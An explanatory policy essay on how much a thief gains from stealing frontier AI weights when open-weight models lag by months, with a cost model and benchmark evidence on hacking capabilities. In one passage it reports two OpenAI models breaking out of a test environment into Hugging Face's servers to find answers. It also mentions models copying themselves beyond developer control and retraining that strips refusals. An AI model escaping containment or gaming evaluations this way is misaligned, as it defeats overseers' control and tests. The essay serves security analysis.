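# Who still gains from stealing frontier AI model weights when near-frontier models are free to download

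## Model weights, open models and the question of what theft adds

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over an enormous body of writing. Later rounds of training teach the model to answer questions, write software and decline certain requests. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

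Some companies publish their model weights for anyone to download, while others guard the weights and sell access to the model. Spies or criminals might steal guarded weights, and the American research organisation RAND (2024) has set out in detail what protecting them would take, even against a state that makes the theft a priority. By late 2026, though, the best free models are only some months behind the best guarded ones, which changes how much a thief would gain.

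### What a copy of the weights allows

Running a model is arithmetic. Software turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer after layer to calculate the most likely next fragments of text, picks one and repeats the process. Any sufficiently large set of chips can do this without the developer's permission or a connection to the developer's computers, so a copy works as well for a thief as for the company that trained the model.

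The file can fit on an ordinary hard disk. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in the file). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. RAND says that, apart from the file, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect) and the computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

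Having the weights also gets a thief past most of the developer's safeguards against harmful use. Some of these sit outside the model. Filters screen what users send and what the model returns, staff and software monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and the company bans customers who misuse the service. All of this runs on the developer's machines, so copying the weights is enough to avoid it.

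Refusal training is different because it is in the weights. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, for example, will still refuse them after its weights are copied. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies with such requests, and it will then refuse less often. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describe this kind of retraining as an established way to undo safety training on models whose weights are public. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly without any of the mitigations a developer might build into a model before publishing it.

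One partial exception is a model whose developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also leave the model without some useful abilities. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but a few examples will not teach it a field of knowledge that it never acquired. How much a thief gains by removing the refusals therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

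Nobody can recall a copy, either. A developer can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every user at once, but copies elsewhere stay as they are. Nobody outside sees what the holder of a copy does with it. People planning attacks get that privacy, and defenders value it too. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, its staff ran the analysis on their own computers with GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that, as a result, none of the attacker's data, and none of the credentials it referred to, left its own computers.

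### Closed, open-weight and unreleased models

The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model. Customers may use a chat application or connect their own programs to the model, and some companies let customers pay for extra training on their own examples. In each case, customers send data to the company's servers and get an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers.

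An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The newest prominent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI published in November 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), it is the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, though that does not necessarily make it the most capable. The press often calls such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or training code.

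Developers also use or test models that they have not released, and outsiders seldom hear about these before launch day. One came to light in July 2026 through the intrusion, discussed above, that Hugging Face was investigating. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, then its latest public model, and a more capable unreleased model on hacking exercises when the two broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers. An unreleased model like this one is a more interesting target for a thief than any model on sale because it is further ahead of what he can download.

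Chinese companies make the leading open models. The main ones are Moonshot AI, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third overall with the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking was reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, a state news agency with an interest in the result. But *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, also puts a Chinese model first among open models in at least one field, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leading in hacking and related tasks as of October. American companies publish weights too. Meta has released its Llama models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open models since 2019.

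One reason a company would give away a model that was expensive to build is a shortage of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other firms can host the model on their own machines, so it reaches more users than Moonshot could serve alone. The supply of free models therefore depends on business reasons, which could change and which a thief can't influence.

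### What the thief does not get

Weights are very expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief gets the result of that spending without paying for it, but doesn't get the means to train another such model.

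Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the training data, the training methods or the developer's computing power. The methods include the code, the order and mixture of the training stages, and the tests the developer used to decide which experiments to drop. The thief needs chips even to run the stolen model, and far more of them to train a successor. He can adapt the model to his purposes, but its general ability stays close to what it was when stolen, while the developer moves on to its next model and the free models catch up.

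This matters most for a thief who wants to build AI and not merely use it. Weights are a somewhat awkward target for him. RAND points out that an architecture contains much less information than a set of weights, little enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company, and that many more employees need to know it. In a similar theft in early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Reports of that breach do not suggest that training data or algorithms were stolen.

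A developer can gain some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer puts many questions to the rival's model and trains its own model, which has different weights, on the answers. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The American companies strongly object to this copying.

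### Thefts and leaks so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though some models had leaked. Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them when a copy appeared publicly online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND judges that in at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, the developer permanently lost control of a model that was among the best of its day. Neither leak seems to have hurt its developer much, and Meta deliberately published later Llama models.

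The finding of December 2025 still nearly holds a year later. In October 2026 intruders twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. For a limited set of accounts, they reached what the company called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in Claims Journal. "Secrets" here means passwords and digital keys. Reports differ on which intrusion exposed the incomplete models. Bloomberg ties them to the break-in that Fireworks discovered in early October, whereas Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, ties them to another on 24 October, when the attacker came in through an outside cloud provider.

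Either way, this is weaker evidence than it may sound. Fireworks hosts open models and its customers' versions of them, and it is not a frontier developer. An incomplete model's usefulness depends on how much of it is missing, which the company has not explained. The attackers may not have been after weights at all. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a well-known criminal group seeking money, and places the breaches in a wave of attacks meant to hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Outsiders have now reached parts of some models at a hosting company, but the earlier finding still appears to hold for complete frontier models.

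The public record is decent evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it, but much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one. A criminal group might well sell a stolen model or boast about it, but an intelligence service would keep quiet, and the company might never notice. Even a company that does notice may not disclose the theft. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 forum breach but not the public, who learned of it from the press the following year.

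### Only the difference counts

The marginal value of stealing a frontier model is whatever the stolen model can do for the thief that a free one can't. Reports of the danger tend to compare a successful thief with a person who has no AI at all, which makes the stolen model look very valuable, but the thief could have downloaded Kimi or GLM at no risk. In the debate over open models, Bengio and colleagues similarly discuss judging a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

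The gap between the best closed and the best open models varies by field, and by task within a field. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, but at six to seven months for hacking and related tasks in October. Its researchers also gave the open model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks that need only one click from the victim, against six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A gang that wants to attack Firefox users before the fixes reach them can already do so with a free model, and a stolen one would save it some money or time at most. But for an attacker whose target no free model can break into, a lead of a few months could be the whole value of the theft.

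The answer therefore depends on who the thief is. Thieves differ in their skill at breaking in, and RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority effort of a leading state. What thieves want and what they already have matter at least as much. China has strong AI companies, which make the models that everyone else would fall back on. Other states have capable intelligence services but no AI company near the frontier. Criminal groups want money and will get it the easiest way they can, which at present often means using a stolen password to get into someone else's account. Terrorist groups would want help with a weapon that a closed model refuses to discuss, but they are probably the least able of the four to steal a model that could provide it.

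## Working out what a thief gains over a free model

The four kinds of thief want different things, but the same sum works for all of them. In each month that a thief holds a stolen model, he gains the difference between what it is worth to him and what his best alternative would have been worth. That difference usually shrinks, because the alternative improves and the stolen model doesn't. Adding up the months until the alternative catches up gives the marginal value of the theft, and the thief then has costs to set against it:

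Net gain = (value of stolen model − value of best alternative, added up month by month) − cost of stealing − extra cost of running the model − expected cost of being caught

The value of stolen weights to a thief depends on how much they improve on the thief's best alternative, which may be an open model, a model of the thief's own, or access to the closed model through an account. A criminal who can already use Claude through someone else's account gains little from Claude's weights except privacy and freedom from refusals and bans, no matter how far behind the free models are.

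A rival can also recreate much of a model, for example by distillation. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, calls distillation an imperfect substitute for the weights, and thinks good design could make stealing weights cost far more than recreating them. That is a sensible target against a thief who would otherwise have to build the whole model himself, but one who already has a good free model will give up much sooner, because most of what he would steal is free.

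An attempt costs money whether or not it works, so a thief with a one-in-four chance of success should compare a quarter of the gain with the full cost of trying. The cost of running the stolen model counts only to the extent that it exceeds the cost of running a free one, since a large free model needs chips too. The expected loss from being caught is the chance of discovery times the damage, and it depends on what the thief does with the model. Dave Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious model that appears in public. A thief can avoid this test by keeping the model private.

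Banerjee also suggests that developers would tighten their security after a theft, which might leave attackers with only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. If they have only one, a thief who steals this year's model can't steal next year's, so a patient thief might wait.

### The marginal-risk method

The comparison comes from the debate over whether companies should publish weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain how to judge open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. Under their method, an analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states any assumptions.

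Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two cases they worked through themselves, they found that open models added little to automated searches for software flaws, partly because hackers had long had tools for that. Open models did make it much easier to create fake sexual images of real people, which had previously taken some skill with Photoshop. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that the finding on software flaws is now outdated, so any comparison of this kind needs to state when it was made.

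NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adopted the method in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In the report's background chapter, it counted a risk from publishing weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies and from the open models already in circulation. Of these comparisons, the one with open models carries over to theft, because nobody can withdraw those models and any thief can use them. NTIA also recommended that the government track how long open models take to match closed ones, a lag that greatly affects how much a thief gains.

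Regulators and developers have since applied similar reasoning to security. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commits developers to guarding their models against theft, but exempts any model less capable than at least one that the public can download. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found a related clause in Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025, which lets the company adjust its security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Both rules depend on whether a capability gap exists, but a thief also cares how wide it is and how long it will last.

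### What a lead of some months is worth

In the simplest case, one number measures capability and the thief values every point equally. Suppose that open models gain g points a month and trail the stolen model by L months. They are gL points behind at the moment of the theft, and the gap closes steadily to zero over L months. On a graph of the gap over time, the thief's total advantage is the area of a triangle with height gL and base L. That area is gL²/2 point-months, where a point-month is a one-point advantage held for one month. Because the lag sets both the height and the base, doubling it quadruples the advantage if the pace of progress stays the same.

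In an example with invented numbers, a thief steals a model at level 100 when the best open model is at level 90 and six months behind. His advantage starts at ten points and averages five over the six months, which makes 30 point-months. A criminal group that values a point-month at $10,000 would gain $300,000 over using the free model. A state racing another state might value a point-month at $20 million, so it would gain $600 million. If the theft costs $50 million, the criminals lose nearly all of that, while the state comes out $550 million ahead before running costs and any cost of being caught.

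A state that needs three months to get the stolen model running loses three quarters of its $600 million, because only 7.5 of the 30 point-months remain three months into the lag.

Open models also improve less smoothly than the triangle implies, because they arrive as separate releases. If the free model stayed at 90 for all six months and was then replaced by one at 100, the thief would gain 60 point-months instead of 30.

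### Thresholds, levelling off and rivals

Few thieves value every point equally. Some need a model for one particular job, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, and have no use for more ability than that job requires. With the same invented models, a thief whose job needs level 85 gains nothing, because the free model can already do it. One who needs level 95 gains three months, the time it takes free models to improve from 90 to 95. One who needs level 110 also gains nothing, because the stolen model can't do the job, and at this pace free models will be able to do it in a year.

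If the theft costs $50 million, only the thief who needs level 95 could gain enough to justify it. He would need to value having the ability early at more than about $17 million a month. His gain grows in proportion to the lag, not its square, because each additional month of lag gives him one more month of early access to the ability.

For other thieves, each additional point is worth less than the one before, and the value eventually levels off. A scam message that already convinces its reader gains little from better prose. If a model's value to a gang stops rising at level 95, the gang's advantage drops from 30 point-months to 7.5, because the free model needs to gain only five points, which takes three months. The advantage would still be 7.5 if the stolen model were at level 200.

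A state or company in a race values a model by how it compares with a rival's. Points can be worth far more to such a thief than to criminals, which is why the state in the example pays 2,000 times as much. But the thief's gain shrinks as the rival improves. If the thief steals the rival's best model and the rival improves at the same pace as the open models, the thief matches the rival on the day of the theft but is ten points behind six months later, the same gap he would have had with a free model.

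Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, made a similar distinction in an interview with Rodriguez, published by Rodriguez and Harris as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where he would have been. With free models now only months behind, "years" looks too high unless the thief uses the model to speed up his own research. Nevo worried more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", in which case it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later. He is right about the developer's next model, but a thief has no reason to steal weights for this purpose if a free model can do the same terrible thing.

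Lawful customers also differ in this way. Early in 2026 the newsletter Interconnects described people who rely on AI for programming and will always pay for the best model available. It predicted that many businesses will instead find an open model good enough for a task and keep it, because setting up another is expensive.

### Which motives a free model satisfies

Banerjee lists seven reasons to steal weights, but as one of his readers pointed out, two are really reasons not to. An attacker would struggle to profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because he lacks the developer's chips and economies of scale. He would also learn little about how to build the next model, unless the developer had trained the stolen one on internal documents and he could extract the secrets by asking it.

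Another motive for theft is to get a model without safeguards, but a free model meets that need almost completely. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the open model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and it refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A free model also allows private use, a motive Banerjee doesn't list. A thief who wants only these two things has no reason to steal a frontier model unless its remaining lead in ability matters to him.

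The gain from selling the weights to a state is harder to assess. Banerjee suggests that a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but then doubts it, partly because free models are so close behind. A rational buyer would pay no more than it would gain over using a free model, which in the invented example is $600 million on the first day, $150 million after three months and nothing after six. The criminals who would gain only $0.3 million by using the model themselves might therefore still steal it if they had such a buyer waiting. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build very advanced AI would be interested, so there may be few buyers.

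Free models substitute least well for early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing one that speeds up AI research, and imagines a model that makes a lagging country's research five times faster. Because the advantage grows with the square of the lag, a model nine months ahead of the free ones would give 67.5 point-months at the pace in the example, against 30 for a model six months ahead. The thief may also keep some of the benefit after the free models catch up, because what he builds with the stolen model can stay useful. The point-month figures don't include this later benefit, so it has to be counted separately.

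This calculation hardly applies to the other two entries. An activist might publish a company's weights because he believes all models should be open, and a free model from another company would not satisfy him. His leak would put the public only some months ahead of the free models. Banerjee's other case is a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, and someone else's weights are no substitute for its own.

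### Where the sum can mislead

The gap between a stolen model and a free one varies by field, so an estimate of a thief's gain should compare them on the task he has in mind. Test points are also somewhat arbitrary, since a rise from 90 to 100 need not mean as much as one from 80 to 90. Subtracting one score from the other can even understate the gain, because a thief can use the stolen model for the hard steps and a free one for the rest. Williams and colleagues note that people can do more harm with two models of slightly different strengths than with either alone.

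The stolen and free models should also be compared as the thief would use them, after he has retrained both. An untouched free model is too weak a baseline and makes theft look more rewarding than it is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) did something like this to decide whether OpenAI could safely publish its gpt-oss models. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what other open models could do. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through further training.

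A model can be dangerous even if a thief would gain little by stealing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies judge each new model against those already available, so every step looks small while the total danger grows. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are also inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world that has modern AI or one without it. The world as it is, free models included, is the right baseline for predicting what a thief will do, but not for judging how much danger everyone else is in. In the example, the thief loses his reason to steal when the free model reaches level 95, but anyone can then download the same ability.

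The values are guesses, because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights and there are no prices to go by. Lawful customers' choices are a poor guide. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones and did only about 10% better on tests, yet they handled around 80% of the text. Some customers paid more for a closed model that did worse. Nagle and Yue could not tell whether habit, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models explained this. In a 2026 snapshot of the same service, the investor Tunguz found that open models handled 69% of the text (*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). If paying customers' choices can differ this much from test scores and change this quickly, a thief may well misjudge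 the value of the weights he steals.

One way to handle the guesswork is to calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer. In the example, a theft that costs $50 million for 30 point-months breaks even at about $1.7 million per point-month. For the theft to pay for the criminals, the estimate of what a point-month is worth to them would have to be nearly 170 times too low. For it to lose money for the state, the state's estimate would have to be 12 times too high. Rough guesses are therefore good enough in both cases, but not for a thief who values a point-month at close to $1.7 million.

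## How far the best open models trail the best closed ones

In mid-2026, the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Estimates of the lag in hacking range from four to seven months, depending on the test and on how the testers count. On the hardest hacking tasks, the difference in ability has at times been much larger than a lag of a few months would suggest.

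### One score from many tests

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. No single benchmark can compare models over a long period, because either the newer models get nearly every task right or the older ones get nearly every task wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

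A gap on such a scale can be measured in points, as the difference between the best closed and best open models' scores on a given day, or in months, as the time since the best closed model was only as good as the best open model is now. Epoch AI did both in October 2025 for the period since January 2023, and found average gaps of 7 points and about three months. The margins of error were wide, at 0 to 14 points and 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap also varied a lot over the period. In 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

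Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 for the first five months of that year. This time it found a gap of 8 points (range 7 to 11) and a lag of four months. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is also roughly 8 points, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart.

### Four months or seven

The two results from May 2026 don't agree very well. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

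Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Every score has some error, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

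For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, it had passed only GPT-5. Under the lenient rule, it might also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, since the margins of error on their scores overlap a good deal.

The remaining month is probably due to uneven progress. Closed models improve in jumps, so a two-year average of 14 points a year may not hold in any given half-year.

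The strict count is the better guide to a thief's gain because he needs only a fair estimate of how much better the closed model is and for how long, not proof that it is better. If open models also improve by 14 points a year, they need about seven months to gain 8 points, and the thief's total advantage as the gap closes is about 27 point-months. With a lag of four months, it would be only 16.

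Closed models have improved quickly since May, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October, and Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. The May comparison predates the open models released in the second half of the year, so the current gap on this index is uncertain. If it were still 8 points, the best open model would score 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Subtracting Kimi K2.6's score from 174 gives 22 points, but that compares an April model with a November one. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in (OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147 between the two studies), so scores from different editions are only roughly comparable.

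The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag in its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

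### Months of lag and gaps in ability

An open model that lags by six months could be slightly worse at a task or unable to do it at all. In CAISI's results, the size of GLM-5.2's shortfall varies widely from task to task. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected security teams in April 2026.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
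| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on flaws in Chrome | 21.4% | 57.2% |

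Both models get almost everything right on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Their near-tie therefore doesn't show that the open model has caught up in mathematics.

CAISI allows for this in its overall ranking by using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and it gives the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

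Suppose one model has a 400-point lead over another. The stronger model succeeds 91% of the time on a task that the weaker one solves half the time, 99.5% of the time on a task that the weaker one solves 95% of the time, and about 9% of the time on a task that the weaker one solves 1% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 41 percentage points on one test and fewer than ten on the others. A thief who wants a model for a particular job should compare the two on tests about as hard as that job, because an average over easier tasks will make the free model look like a better substitute than it is.

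In October, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open models struggled even with those.

### Hacking: the tests up to July 2026

The evidence is better for hacking than for any other single field, because two governments test models' hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test, and published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026.

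The first kind of test is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job and little security experience, while the hardest 8 typically require ten or more years in security. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

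The second kind is a simulated company network. In one network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, an attack on about 20 machines takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task.

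Together, these tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat those jumps.

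Lyptus Research found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5.7 months on a separate set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus measures a model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can handle, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

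The effect of the April jumps became clear later in July, when the two governments tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies heavily on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program up to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, which an attacker needs to take over the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

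The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so they were comparing roughly what a thief would compare. But they ran only a few tests on Kimi K3, and 0 out of 41 doesn't prove that it could never succeed. A model with a 7% chance at each flaw would fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness. If so, open models may keep up on common tasks but stay well behind on the hardest ones. Closed models' weights would then be worth more to a thief who needs them for hard tasks than the average lag implies.

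On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half the work. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker with hundreds of possible victims, but it is much less useful against one particular network, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

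### Hacking: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models soon got better at the hard tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, figures that the vendor EvoLink repeats. Z.ai still placed closed models ahead. Its testing was also somewhat generous. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's Hugging Face page, Z.ai pooled results from three revisions, counting anything the model achieved in any of them. But Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is almost the same as the two governments' 24%, so the pooling probably explains little of the rise.

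The attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 built from published security fixes support the same conclusion. The task is similar to ExploitBench, which also shows the model the fix for each flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that a victim could lose saved passwords and any file on the computer just by loading the attacker's web page.

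Epoch has a version of its index that covers only hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160. That falls between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), a lag of 6 to 7 months. The best closed models at the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of these numbers rest on only a few tests.

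The index also shows that a gap in ability can grow much faster than a lag in months. Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, 8 points above GPT-5.4's score in March. An open model that matched GPT-5.4 in March would have been 8 points behind the frontier about a month later.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that GLM-5.3 crosses the same threshold as Mythos Preview "by all measures". That is too strong, because GLM-5.3 scores five points lower on Epoch's index. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, are more careful. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they describe both models as able to build complete attacks without human help. This description is compatible with Epoch's scores if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often or on easier targets.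 That difference might not matter to a thief who needs only an occasional success.

AISI and Epoch measured the gap differently, so their estimates of 4 to 7 months in July and 6 to 7 months in October don't show that open models fell further behind. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August (Z.ai held its weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Counted from release to release, the gap between GPT-5.4 in March and GLM-5.3 in August is only five months.

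The newest result shows that the measured lag depends on which dates are compared. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag from June is four months to the release, five to the weights and six to AISI's publication. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while freely available models have become more capable.

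The last way of counting the lag is the most relevant to a thief. Because open models arrive as separate releases, the lag grows by a month every month and then drops when the next one comes out. A thief who steals a model just before a big open release may gain very little. The gain could be largest just after a release, if the next one is a long way off.

### How the tests can mislead

Developers of open models may tune them to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch says its own figures may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied in full to Epoch's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

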